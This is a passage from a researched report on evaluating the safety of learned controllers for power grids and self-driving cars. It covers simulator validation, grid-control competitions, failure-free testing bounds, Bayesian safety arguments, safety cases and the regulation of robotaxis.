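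The simulated behaviour of other road users is harder to check by replay, since a recorded driver can't react to a controller that behaves differently. The evaluator can collect real cases in which a car cut in or braked suddenly and compare the spread of human reaction times with the simulated spread, especially the slowest few per cent, which matter most. A track test with a towed dummy car can check the controller's braking, but not how a surprised human driver behind it would respond.

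On a grid, the evaluator has to find out how the relays are actually set. Engineers can apply a test voltage to a relay and record when it trips. This would also reveal limits like the one on repeated voltage dips, which was missing from South Australia's models. If engineers can't test every relay, the evaluator can draw the unknown settings at random from a plausible range as part of each scenario, so that the estimate reflects the uncertainty about them.

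The software in the simulator must also match the software in use. Companies often shrink a neural network so that it runs fast enough on the vehicle's computer, for example by storing its parameters with fewer digits. Participants in the study *In the Driver's Seat* described repeating simulation tests after such changes. Without these repeat tests, the results would be for the full-size network, which won't be deployed.

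The most convincing check is a prediction written down before the event, because nobody can tune the simulator to a result that doesn't exist yet. Engineers could use the simulator to predict the voltage at ten substations before operators switch out a line, or a car's stopping distance on a wet track before the test. The evaluator should also decide in advance how large an error would count against the simulator.

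If a team re-enacts only the failures found in simulation, it can discover which of them aren't real, but it can't discover failures that the simulator missed. It should therefore also try scenarios that the simulator rates as narrowly safe.

### From ordinary conditions to extreme ones

The chance of a real failure can't exceed the sum of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{real failure}) \le P(\text{simulated failure}) + P(\text{real failure, but safe in simulation})$$

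Suppose the first term is one in a million. To measure the second, the evaluator runs 300 randomly chosen scenarios both in the simulator and in reality, and the simulator never misses a real failure. By the zero-failure rule, the second term could still be as high as 1%, ten thousand times the first. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take 3 million matched tests, about as many as testing the controller in reality without a simulator.

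Statistical agreement in ordinary conditions therefore can't justify a very small failure probability. Physical understanding can sometimes provide the missing justification. A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so a simulator that predicts it well at 50, 70 and 90 kilometres per hour on a dry road gives us good reason to trust its prediction at 110, but much less reason to trust its predictions on ice, where the tyres behave differently.

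The same reasoning applies to a grid with overvoltage relays. On an ordinary day none of them trips, so a model with the right relay settings and a model with the wrong ones produce identical voltages. Even a year of perfect agreement with measured voltages is no evidence about which model is correct. An evaluator can check the settings only with a bench test or with data from a disturbance large enough to trip a relay.

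## Judging learned power-grid controllers

Much of the evidence about learned grid controllers comes from Grid2Op, a simulator that the French grid operator RTE developed for the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions. Competitors submit an agent, usually trained by reinforcement learning, and the organisers measure how well it keeps a simulated grid running.

### How an agent runs the grid and loses it

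*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 competition, which attracted more than 300 participants. The simulation advances in five-minute steps. At each step the agent receives the complete state of the grid, including the flow on every line and the demand and generation at every substation. It can take no action, switch a line in or out, rearrange the connections inside a substation, or change the output of generators (redispatch).

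Redispatch is expensive and switching is cheap, but the number of possible switching actions is enormous. Each line, generator and load at a substation connects to one of two conductors called busbars, so a substation with ten such elements has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, arrangements. Agents in 2020 had more than 70,000 switching actions to choose from. They could try an action in the simulator before taking it, but they could not foresee demand or outages.

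After each action, the simulator calculates the new steady-state power flows. A line that stays overloaded for too long, for example 15 minutes, disconnects, and the agent has to wait hours before it can reconnect it. The line's power shifts to other lines, which may then overload too. The run ends in a "blackout" as soon as any substation loses some of its demand. Survival time therefore doesn't measure how severe a blackout is, because cutting off one small town ends the run just as cutting off the whole grid does.

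The organisers tested each agent on 24 one-week scenarios and ranked the agents by average score. An agent scored 0 if it did no better than doing nothing and 80 if it finished the week, with up to 20 more points for cheaper operation. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won the robustness track with 59.26. Every agent failed to finish the same nine weeks, nearly all of them in winter, so even the winner had a blackout in at least 37.5% of its tests, which readers can't tell from the average score.

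### An opponent that disconnects lines

In the robustness track, a program called the opponent attacks the grid while the agent runs it (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020, *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*). Once in every 24-hour period, at a random time, the opponent disconnects one of ten lines for four hours. Its chance of choosing a given line is proportional to the line's current loading divided by its average loading. A line that is at 90% of its capacity and averages 60% is therefore 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as a line at its average loading.

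The opponent's attacks changed the ranking. An agent from State Grid of China outscored Baidu's 73.7 to 71.2 without the opponent, but scored 45.0 to Baidu's 61.1 with it. A strong agent from an earlier competition, which had no opponent, fell from 58.2 to 19.1 when attacked. This suggests that training against attacks helps, although Omnes and colleagues had only one agent from the earlier competition to compare.

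Surviving the opponent's attacks is good evidence that an agent can handle single outages, but it doesn't give a failure probability. The designers made the attacks dangerous, evenly spread and hard to predict, and did not fit them to outage records. One attack a day causes 365 outages a year among ten lines. If each real line failed once every two years, the ten lines would have five outages a year, so the opponent would cause outages 73 times as often as they really occur.

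Dividing the blackout rate by 73 wouldn't correct for this. Some blackouts may result from winter demand without any attack, and others would need outages that this opponent never causes, such as two lines on the same towers failing in a storm. The opponent is in effect a proposal distribution without a base distribution. Its selection rule is public, so an evaluator with real outage rates could calculate importance weights, but only for the kinds of outage the opponent can produce.

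For a more systematic check, Omnes and colleagues switched off the opponent and, at every step, simulated the loss of each of the ten lines to see whether anything would overload. For all ten, Baidu's agent left the grid better prepared than a simple program that only reconnects lines. The second- and third-placed agents were not clearly better than that program, probably because they relied on reacting after an outage. Such agents are more exposed if a second line fails before they have finished responding.

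### Mean survival time and blackout risk

Most later studies report the average number of steps an agent survives. Suppose two agents each run 100 episodes of 8,064 steps, or 28 days, and both survive 7,937 steps on average. The first agent has two blackouts, each 6,350 steps before the end, and finishes the other 98 episodes. The second has 50 blackouts, each 254 steps (about 21 hours) before the end. The risk of a blackout within 28 days is 2% for the first agent and 50% for the second. The standard deviation is also misleading, because it is larger for the safer agent (889 steps, compared with 127).

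In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) adapted the method behind AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by searching through possible future moves. When a line on their 14-bus grid reaches 98% of its limit, the agent searches for sequences of switching actions that keep the grid running longest. Over about 100 episodes, it averaged 7,937 steps, or 98.43% of the maximum, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing. The researchers describe the benchmark as effectively solved.

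They did not report how many episodes ended in a blackout, but the average and the standard deviation of 515 steps set a minimum. If there are few blackouts, each must cost many steps to produce the same average loss, and that increases the standard deviation. With a mean loss of $m$ steps and a standard deviation of $s$, the share of episodes with a blackout is at least

$$\frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2} = \frac{127^2}{127^2+515^2} \approx 5.7\%$$

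At that rate, the small grid would have a blackout about every 16 months, even without an opponent. The minimum is approximate because both figures are averages over four training runs. They also come from each run's best point, so they somewhat overstate performance.

Average survival times can show how few test runs a controller could have completed. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, trained a neural network to predict the highest line loading after each possible action. Their agent then chooses from the actions with the lowest predictions. On a 118-bus grid where an opponent could disconnect up to three lines at once, the agent survived an average of 435.4 of 2,017 steps over five test weeks. That is 2,177 steps in total, so it completed at most one of the five weeks. The strongest agent in the comparison averaged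 717.6 steps, so it also completed at most one.

The table applies this reasoning to two more agents. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues, 2025) gives each power line its own agent and trains a manager to choose which one acts. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) adds a runtime shield, a program that checks each action before it takes effect.

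| Study | Grid and extremes tested | Test episodes | Average survival | Episodes with a blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zetto and colleagues | 14 buses, no opponent | about 100 of 28 days | 98.4% | at least about 6% |
| Fabrizio and colleagues | 14 buses, no opponent | 10 of 28 days | 75.8% | at least 3 |
| Dogoulis and Cordy | 14 buses, no opponent | 5 of 7 days | 100% | 0 |
| Dogoulis and Cordy | 36 buses, planned maintenance | 5 of 7 days | 88.0% | at least 1 |
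| Dogoulis and Cordy | 118 buses, maintenance and up to three attacked lines | 5 of 7 days | 21.6% | at least 4 |
| Malik | 14 buses, a forced line outage | 20 of 17 hours | 100% | 0 |

Only Fabrizio and colleagues show how long each test episode lasted. The other studies give averages, so a reader can't tell how early the worst blackout came or which conditions caused it.

The two failure-free records are also short. By the zero-failure bound, five weeks without a blackout are compatible with a chance of one as high as 45% in any week, and Malik's 20 episodes with a chance as high as 14% per episode. To show that blackouts happen less than once in ten years, an agent would need about 1,560 test weeks without one, under conditions that represent those it will meet in use.

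### A shield that looks one step ahead

To enforce safety whatever the learned policy proposes, Malik's shield simulates each proposed action one step ahead and rejects it if any line would exceed its limit. In the stress test, a single-level policy without the shield survived 50 of 200 steps on average. Adding the shield raised the average to 158, and combining the shield with the hierarchical policy raised it to 200.

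The shield evidently helped, but it did not keep the grid within its limits. With the shielded single-level policy, the highest line loading averaged 114% of the limit, and at least five of the 20 episodes must have ended early. A shield can reject harmful actions, but after an outage there may be no good action available.

The shield's fallback also matters. In the version in Malik's appendix, the shield rejects any action predicted to leave a line above 98% and does nothing instead. Suppose an outage has pushed a line to 110% and the agent proposes a switch that would lower it to 102%. The shield would reject the switch and leave the line at 110%, where it may soon disconnect. A better rule would compare each action with doing nothing. Elsewhere the paper describes a shield that searches for the nearest safe action, so an evaluator would have to establish which version produced the results.

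A one-step check can also approve an action that causes trouble 20 minutes later, so Malik proposes looking further ahead. On a larger grid, the single-level policy survived all 200 steps even without the shield, so that test was too easy to show whether the shield prevents blackouts. At five minutes per step, 200 steps last less than 17 hours, so an episode can miss the daily peak in demand.

### Tighter limits and higher demand

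*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a separate set of simulated grid tasks that run quickly on graphics processors. In one task, an agent decides every half hour for a day which of 54 generators to run on a 118-bus grid, and at what output. The stress tests either cut every line's rating to 85% or raise demand by 15%. The researchers ran each method for 250 one-day episodes in each condition. The table gives the share of steps with an overloaded line.

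| Controller | Cost per day, normal conditions | Normal conditions | Lower line ratings | Higher demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, rewarded only for low cost | £1.58 million | 35.5% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| Cheapest generators first | £2.89 million | 12.4% | 33.7% | 16.8% |
| Learned, with penalties for violations | £3.50 million | 5.9% | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| All generators on | £4.34 million | 3.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

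Penalties made the learned controller much safer. But under normal conditions it still had 1.7 times as many overloads as a rule that keeps every generator on, and with lower line ratings it had 3.1 times as many. Testing only under normal conditions would have understated the difference. The simulation records each overload and keeps running, so these figures compare overload rates rather than blackout rates.

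Pan and colleagues also plotted every episode, which shows the tail better than an average does. They write that for the cost-only agent, the worst tenth of episodes had overload costs more than ten times the mean. That can't be true of the whole tenth, because those episodes would then add up to more than the total for all episodes. The figure presumably describes the worst few. Even so, it shows that a few bad episodes account for much of the overload cost.

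### Failures the simulators can't produce

The Iberian cascade of overvoltage trips took less than half a minute from the first large trip to collapse, so it would fit between two of Grid2Op's five-minute steps. The competition rules cover lines lost to overloads, maintenance, random outages and attacks, but not power plants that trip on high voltage, so an agent isn't trained to handle plants with unchecked relay settings. The agent also receives accurate data on the whole grid at every step, whereas FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 had lost their alarms.

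These omissions can affect what an agent learns. Zetto and colleagues found that their agent learned faster and more consistently when it received only line loads than when it also received voltages and all the other data. They suggest that the extra data acted as noise. Another likely reason is that line overloads are the main cause of failure in this simulator, so voltage readings add little. However, an agent that receives only line loads could not detect a dangerous rise in voltage.

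PowerZooJax has a similar gap. On its 141-bus local network, no voltage rose above the reference value in any test, even when the researchers doubled the solar capacity. An agent could pass all of these tests without having to prevent an overvoltage.

Learned agents may also put the grid into arrangements that its operators have never used. Zetto and colleagues found that removing too many unusual arrangements from the list of actions made their agent worse, so some of its success seems to depend on them. The operating record has no data on such arrangements, and engineers may not have checked the relay settings for them. An evaluator could list the arrangements an agent uses most and test each in a detailed simulation of voltages and relays.

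### What common benchmarks make possible

A shared benchmark lets research groups test their agents on the same grid and compare the results. The 2020 competition used hidden scenarios for its final tests, and one team's score fell by ten points because it had tuned its agent too closely to the earlier scenarios. Shared tests also allow a fair comparison between simple methods and learned agents. In the track with varying shares of renewable power, a hand-written program that simulated 200 switching actions came second with 49.32, just behind Baidu's learned agent with 51.06. Marot and colleagues point out that this limits how much of the performance can be credited to machine learning.

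With Grid2Op, an evaluator can replay the same week of demand and outages with a new version of an agent, which is impossible on a real grid. Grid2Op also works with other power-flow simulators, including industrial ones, so researchers can move an agent to a more realistic grid model without starting again.

Evaluators could avoid small samples because simulation is fast. Fabrizio and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to simulate a 28-day episode, not counting the agent's own computing time. At that rate, 3,000 episodes would take about a month on one processor or eight hours on 100. If none ended in a blackout, evaluators could be 95% confident that the chance of a blackout was below 0.1% per episode. PowerZooJax can simulate more than 50,000 steps a second in the generator task, or a million days in about 15 minutes. Evaluators who test an agent on only five or 20 episodes are therefore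 largely choosing to do so, at least on small grids. A larger sample would still not include the missing failure modes.

### Agents as assistants to operators

Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, did not expect fully autonomous agents to run grids any time soon. They designed a competition in which the agent also had to warn a human operator when it was likely to fail. A warning counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout, and it scored more if it named the right part of the grid. To discourage constant alarms, each warning used one unit of the operator's attention. The agent could hold at most three units and regained 1.5 a day.

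This competition represented the operator with a formula, and a warning had no effect on the grid. The score therefore measured whether an agent could recognise an approaching failure, not whether a person could use the warning to prevent it. That ability still matters because an agent that fails without warning is harder to supervise. None of the agents in the studies described here were tested with working operators, and Malik calls such trials a critical step towards deployment.

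A useful trial could put experienced operators in a training simulator and give them the same difficult scenarios with and without the agent's advice. The evaluator would record how much demand they failed to meet, how long they took to act and how often they followed bad advice. Some scenarios should involve rising voltage or a wrong relay setting, so that the agent gives confident but mistaken advice.

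## Combining the evidence into a decision to deploy

The evaluator now has very different kinds of evidence, such as miles driven, relay settings checked on a bench, failures found by a search and perhaps a simulated failure rate. Someone then has to decide whether to deploy the controller, and usually where and in what numbers. A very low estimate of the failure rate isn't enough by itself to decide this, because the reasoning behind it may be wrong.

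### How likely is the argument to be wrong?

A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives that chance on the condition that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, split the overall probability in two to allow for a flawed argument. Let $d$ be the chance that the argument is flawed, $r$ the report's estimate, and $r'$ the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Then

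$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = (1-d)\,r + d\,r'$$

Suppose simulations of a controller give a $10^{-8}$ chance of disaster per hour, but there is a 1% chance that the simulation model is badly wrong and the true figure is $10^{-5}$. The overall chance of disaster is then about $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, eleven times the simulated estimate, and 91% of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Making the controller ten times safer in the model would lower the total only to $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$. Halving the chance that the model is wrong would lower it to $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so testing more relays on the bench would probably help more than running another million simulations.

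Doubt about an argument could also mean that the true risk is lower, but Ord and his co-authors reply that when an estimate is already tiny, almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that no argument is certain, so some doubt always remains. A second, independent argument that reaches the same conclusion can still reduce that doubt. Splitting and importance sampling aren't independent in this sense if both use the same simulator, because one wrong relay setting would distort both estimates.

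The 1% has the least support of any number in the calculation. Ord and colleagues collected error rates from other fields. In one statistical model, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny of the top journals, and hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. We can infer little about grid simulators from either figure. If the doubt is 0.1% instead of 1%, the total in the example is $2 \times 10^{-8}$, and if it is 10%, the total is $10^{-6}$. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims proved wrong, and how badly.

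An evaluator can also reduce the harm that a wrong argument would do. Slides by Strigini (2025) give the example of someone who is 90% sure that the failure probability is $10^{-7}$ per mission, but who can otherwise say only that it is below $10^{-2}$. The overall failure probability is then bounded at about $10^{-3}$. Safety analyses often contain unused material that would support a weaker "backup claim", such as $10^{-4}$. If that claim is secure, the bound falls to about $10^{-5}$ without any change to the main estimate. For a grid controller, the backup claim might rest on the operators' ability to switch it off.

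### What testing can't show in advance

Regulators require some aircraft equipment to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) worked out what testing can contribute to such a claim. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for $t_0$ hours without failing should give it a probability of

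$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

of running another $t$ hours without failing. The chance of another $t_0$ hours is therefore 50%, and an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours takes a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. Running copies in parallel helps less than one might hope. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

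Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that cause rare failures can remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and the only direct way to rule that out is another long test.

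A failure estimate based on redundancy depends on whether the redundant parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three separately written versions of a program that vote on every output, each wrong once in a million executions. If the versions fail independently, two will be wrong together about three times in $10^{12}$ executions, or with a probability of about $10^{-8}$ per hour at one execution per second. Without independence, the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Testing for independence means measuring how often two versions fail together, and those joint failures have to be as rare as failures of the whole system.

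The target for cars is less demanding. At 25 miles per hour, the American death rate that RAND used corresponds to about $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. A fleet of Waymo's present size drives enough miles to test such a rate within a couple of years, but only after deployment, among the public. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stress that they never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Faster computers now allow far more simulated testing, so the limit often comes from doubts about the test equipment rather than from the amount of testing. Littlewood and Strigini also accept that society may let a system start work under a less strict requirement, provided everyone treats this as a political choice about acceptable risk.

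### Adding prior evidence to failure-free miles

Bayesian methods can combine a driving record with evidence from design reviews, verification and simulation. The usual method needs a prior, a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure rate before testing, and nobody can justify every detail of one. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial description of the prior. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) start from a single belief, that with probability $\theta$ the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal $\epsilon$. They then find the prior that fits this belief and gives the least favourable answer.

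Let $p$ be the rate the evaluator wants to claim, higher than $\epsilon$. After $n$ miles without a failure, the probability that the true rate is at or below $p$ is at least

$$\frac{\theta e^{-\epsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\epsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

In the worst case, a controller that misses the goal has a failure rate only just above $p$, where it is hardest for a test to distinguish from one that meets the goal.

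In this example, $p$ is the human death rate in the RAND study, $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ per mile, and the goal is a rate 100 times lower. An evaluator who is 90% sure beforehand that the controller meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe as human drivers. RAND's calculation, which uses no prior evidence, gives 275 million miles. The table lists the miles needed for other levels of prior confidence.

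| Confidence beforehand that the controller meets the goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

With 90% confidence beforehand and one death, the same method requires about 1.6 billion miles. Zhao and his co-authors assume only that the rate is at least $10^{-15}$ per mile, so in the worst case a controller that meets the goal is almost perfect, which is very hard to reconcile with even one death. Waymo's record already includes fatal crashes, so the 69 million mile figure, which assumes no deaths, can't apply to it unless the claim covers only deaths that the controller caused.

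Zhao and colleagues also extend the method to a new city or software version. Suppose a controller has completed its 69 million miles in one city. If the evaluator is certain that the controller will be no less safe in the next city, it needs no further miles there. If the evaluator is 99% certain, the controller needs about 19 million more miles, and if 80% certain, about 170 million, more than it needed in the first city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds a similar limit in an example where the new conditions are easier than the old ones. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions, the evaluator has 84.4% confidence in the claim, and adding 1,000 from the old conditions raises this only to 89.9%.

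### Does the prior do all the work?

One objection to the last row of the table is that someone who starts out 95% sure needs no evidence at all. Even for someone who starts out 90% sure, the test adds little confidence. A controller exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would have a 47% chance of completing 69 million miles without a death, so most of the final confidence comes from the initial belief.

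Defenders of the method can reply that every approach depends on prior judgements, and that this one reduces them to a number that others can see and dispute. The method also protects the evaluator from hidden optimism in the rest of the prior. These are good reasons to accept the arithmetic, but they don't establish where the 90% should come from.

Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how similarly verified systems turned out. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, if a development method has succeeded in all of $n$ earlier projects, and we knew nothing about it before, the chance that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Reaching 90% therefore takes eight successes. Here a success means a controller 100 times safer than human drivers. Showing that from road driving alone would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death for each of the eight, and nobody has such a record. Verifying a simple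 emergency-stop system may justify some confidence, but 90% confidence in such an ambitious goal looks out of reach at present. An evaluator would do better to report the whole table than to choose one row.

### A safety case for one hazard

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats a conservative Bayesian calculation as one possible piece of that evidence. The argument also has to cover hazards that have no useful statistics, such as a fleet of robotaxis blocking the streets during a power cut.

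Suppose the operator claims that no car will block a lane for more than five minutes during a power cut covering up to a third of the service area. That claim could rest on three supporting claims, each with its own evidence and defeater (a condition that would undermine it).

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Cars cross 96% of dark junctions without asking for help | Track tests and replays of earlier power cuts | Police officers are directing traffic, which the tests left out |
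| The remote staff keep up with the remaining requests | A drill at 15 requests a minute | Requests arrive faster than that |
| A car that gets no answer within two minutes leaves the lane | Tests with the data link switched off | Parked cars or other robotaxis fill the kerb |

An example with invented numbers shows when the second claim fails. If 1,000 cars each reach a dark junction every four minutes, they make 250 crossings a minute. If 4% of crossings lead to a request, the staff receive 10 requests a minute and can keep up. They can handle at most 15 a minute, or 6% of crossings. If the operator doubles the fleet without hiring anyone, that limit drops to 3%, and the original 4% is too high. The safety case should therefore list the size of the fleet as an assumption.

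The three claims are also less independent than they look. If the mobile network fails along with the power, the second claim fails everywhere at once, and every car that needs help depends on the third. The operator could add and test a backup link, or limit the second claim to power cuts in which the network survives. The narrower claim is easier to defend but leaves out a serious hazard.

It is harder to argue that such a list is complete than to fill it in. The practitioners who worked with Song and colleagues rated the question of completeness for end-to-end driving systems 4.4 out of 5, tied for the highest rating. The review found 16 relevant studies on ways of testing these systems but only one on completeness.

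### Standards and regulation

The older car-safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the harm a system can do when nothing is broken, for instance because its designers didn't foresee a situation. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in ISO 21448. The manufacturer identifies hazards, sets a criterion for acceptable risk, and looks for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour. It must then show that the remaining risk is acceptable in both known and unknown hazardous scenarios, and keep monitoring the cars in use.

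In one of the standard's examples, an automatic emergency braking system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. Suppose a country's cars drive 600 billion kilometres a year and have 200,000 such collisions, or one every 3 million kilometres. By the zero-failure rule, the manufacturer would need about 9 million kilometres of test driving without an unintended braking event. That is feasible, but the same rule would require far too much driving to test for deaths caused by a fully automated car. Betschinske and his co-authors reviewed ways to reduce the test driving required and found a substantial gap in every one.

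The standard recommends exploratory driving and long-term fleet tests to find unknown scenarios. Both are sensible, but they encounter a rare condition only as often as the public would.

The American standard UL 4600 sets out how to examine the evidence behind the safety claims of autonomous systems. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) note in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that the safety case under this standard is updated with experience on the road.

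Regulators are moving the same way. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations vehicle-standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving on 24 June 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), manufacturers must have audited safety management, test credibly and provide structured evidence that their systems pose "no unreasonable risk". They must also monitor and report on performance in service and fit a data recorder. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) says the rules start in January 2027. The United States and China are among the markets that have endorsed them. The phrase "unreasonable risk" doesn't by itself define how rare a scenario must be before a manufacturer may leave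 it untested, so much will depend on what the auditors accept.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Public Utilities Commission issue the permits for robotaxis. Just after the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, both were looking into Waymo's response, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. The Department was also drafting rules to hold remote drivers to high standards, including for responsiveness. These rules matter for rare scenarios like the power cut, in which remote staff were the bottleneck.

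### Measures that work even if the estimate is wrong

Deployment rarely has to be all or nothing, because an operator can exclude the conditions in which the controller is most likely to fail. Suppose that 90% of a self-driving fleet's failure risk comes from the stormiest 2% of hours. Keeping the cars off the road in those hours would cut the risk to a tenth, but if the operator fails to recognise one such hour in ten, 19% of the risk remains. A power grid can't shut down for a heatwave, so excluding extreme heat means handing control back to people at the most difficult moment, and they need regular practice to be ready for it.

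A fallback controller takes over when the main one fails or its confidence drops. Suppose the main controller fails once in 10,000 hours and the fallback fails one time in 1,000 when it is needed. If these failures are independent, both controllers will fail together about once in 10 million hours. If 5% of the main controller's failures happen in conditions that also make the fallback fail, the combined rate is about 50 times as high.

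The fallback must also end in a safe state. Smith has pushed for years to add a minimum standard to the "minimal risk condition", the state a driverless car should reach when it can't continue. He says that a car that pauses in a live lane while it waits for help, which no human driver would do, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation.

Expanding a fleet gradually limits the harm while evidence accumulates. Bishop and colleagues (2022) calculate how much further a fleet can run at an acceptable risk after a period without mishaps. If the evaluator is 92% sure beforehand that the controller has no dangerous design fault, a clean record supports 95% confidence in about five times as much further operation. A year without mishaps for 20 cars then justifies another 100 car-years, which would take the same fleet five years but a fleet of 200 only six months. Being 92% sure is plausible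 for a simple vehicle in a mine or a factory, but Bishop and colleagues don't expect anything like that confidence for cars on public roads, where they apply the method only to a short early period with a few test vehicles.

The calculation also treats each car's operation as a separate test, so it misses failures like Waymo's backlog of requests, which appear only when the fleet is large. Waymo set up its confirmation procedure early in its deployment, when it had far fewer cars. Each increase in fleet size therefore needs its own load test.

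Monitoring near misses gives earlier warning than waiting for crashes, if the logs are detailed enough. A safety monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a real danger. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that if the log records only that a failure occurred, and not which kind, an evaluator who tries to be cautious can still become dangerously overconfident. Zhao and colleagues also advise against basing safety decisions on a falling rate of takeovers by test drivers.

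A stop rule states in advance what will halt the service. Suppose the safety case predicts four serious near misses a week, and the operator will suspend the service if there are ten or more in any week. If the prediction is right, the chance of a needless stop is 0.8% in any given week, and the chance of at least one over a year is about 35%. If the true rate is three times as high, the rule has a 76% chance of triggering in the first week. The operator has to accept some false alarms to get that protection. Some events, such as one the safety case had ruled out, should stop the service at once.

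The decision rule should be set in advance. Zhao and colleagues describe a company that still believes its prior after a death, attributes the death to bad luck and asks for more miles to prove its point. The company might be right, but by then it has a strong incentive to believe that its system is safe.

### Must operators prove they are ready for an earthquake?

After the San Francisco power cut, Koopman said regulators would be "derelict" if they didn't now require "some sort of proof" that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. Cummings called for federal regulation of remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures. Both wanted extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size, according to Insurance Journal. Waymo defended how its cars handled the dark traffic signals and said it was refining its procedures to match its present scale.

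There are reasonable objections to a strict requirement. No operator can prove statistically that its cars handle earthquakes safely, because a city has too few earthquakes. Human drivers don't have to pass an earthquake test, and they also abandon cars and block roads. If Waymo's cars prevent serious injuries, keeping them off the road to wait for proof that no one can produce would also hurt people.

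These points count against demanding a failure probability, but Koopman's request could be read as asking for demonstrations that an operator can pass or fail. The operator could cut the data link to 50 cars at night and time how long each takes to leave the traffic lane, or send its remote staff ten times the usual number of requests. Firefighters could try to move a stalled car without help from the company. Smith wants local officials involved in this kind of planning because they are often among the best informed and have the least power.

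Such drills would not cover broken roads or fallen bridges, so the operator would also need a cautious default, such as having cars park clear of emergency routes when the ground shakes and stay there. The request seems fair on those terms. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the power cut, but a company with 20 could reasonably face a lighter version, because 20 stalled cars are only a nuisance.
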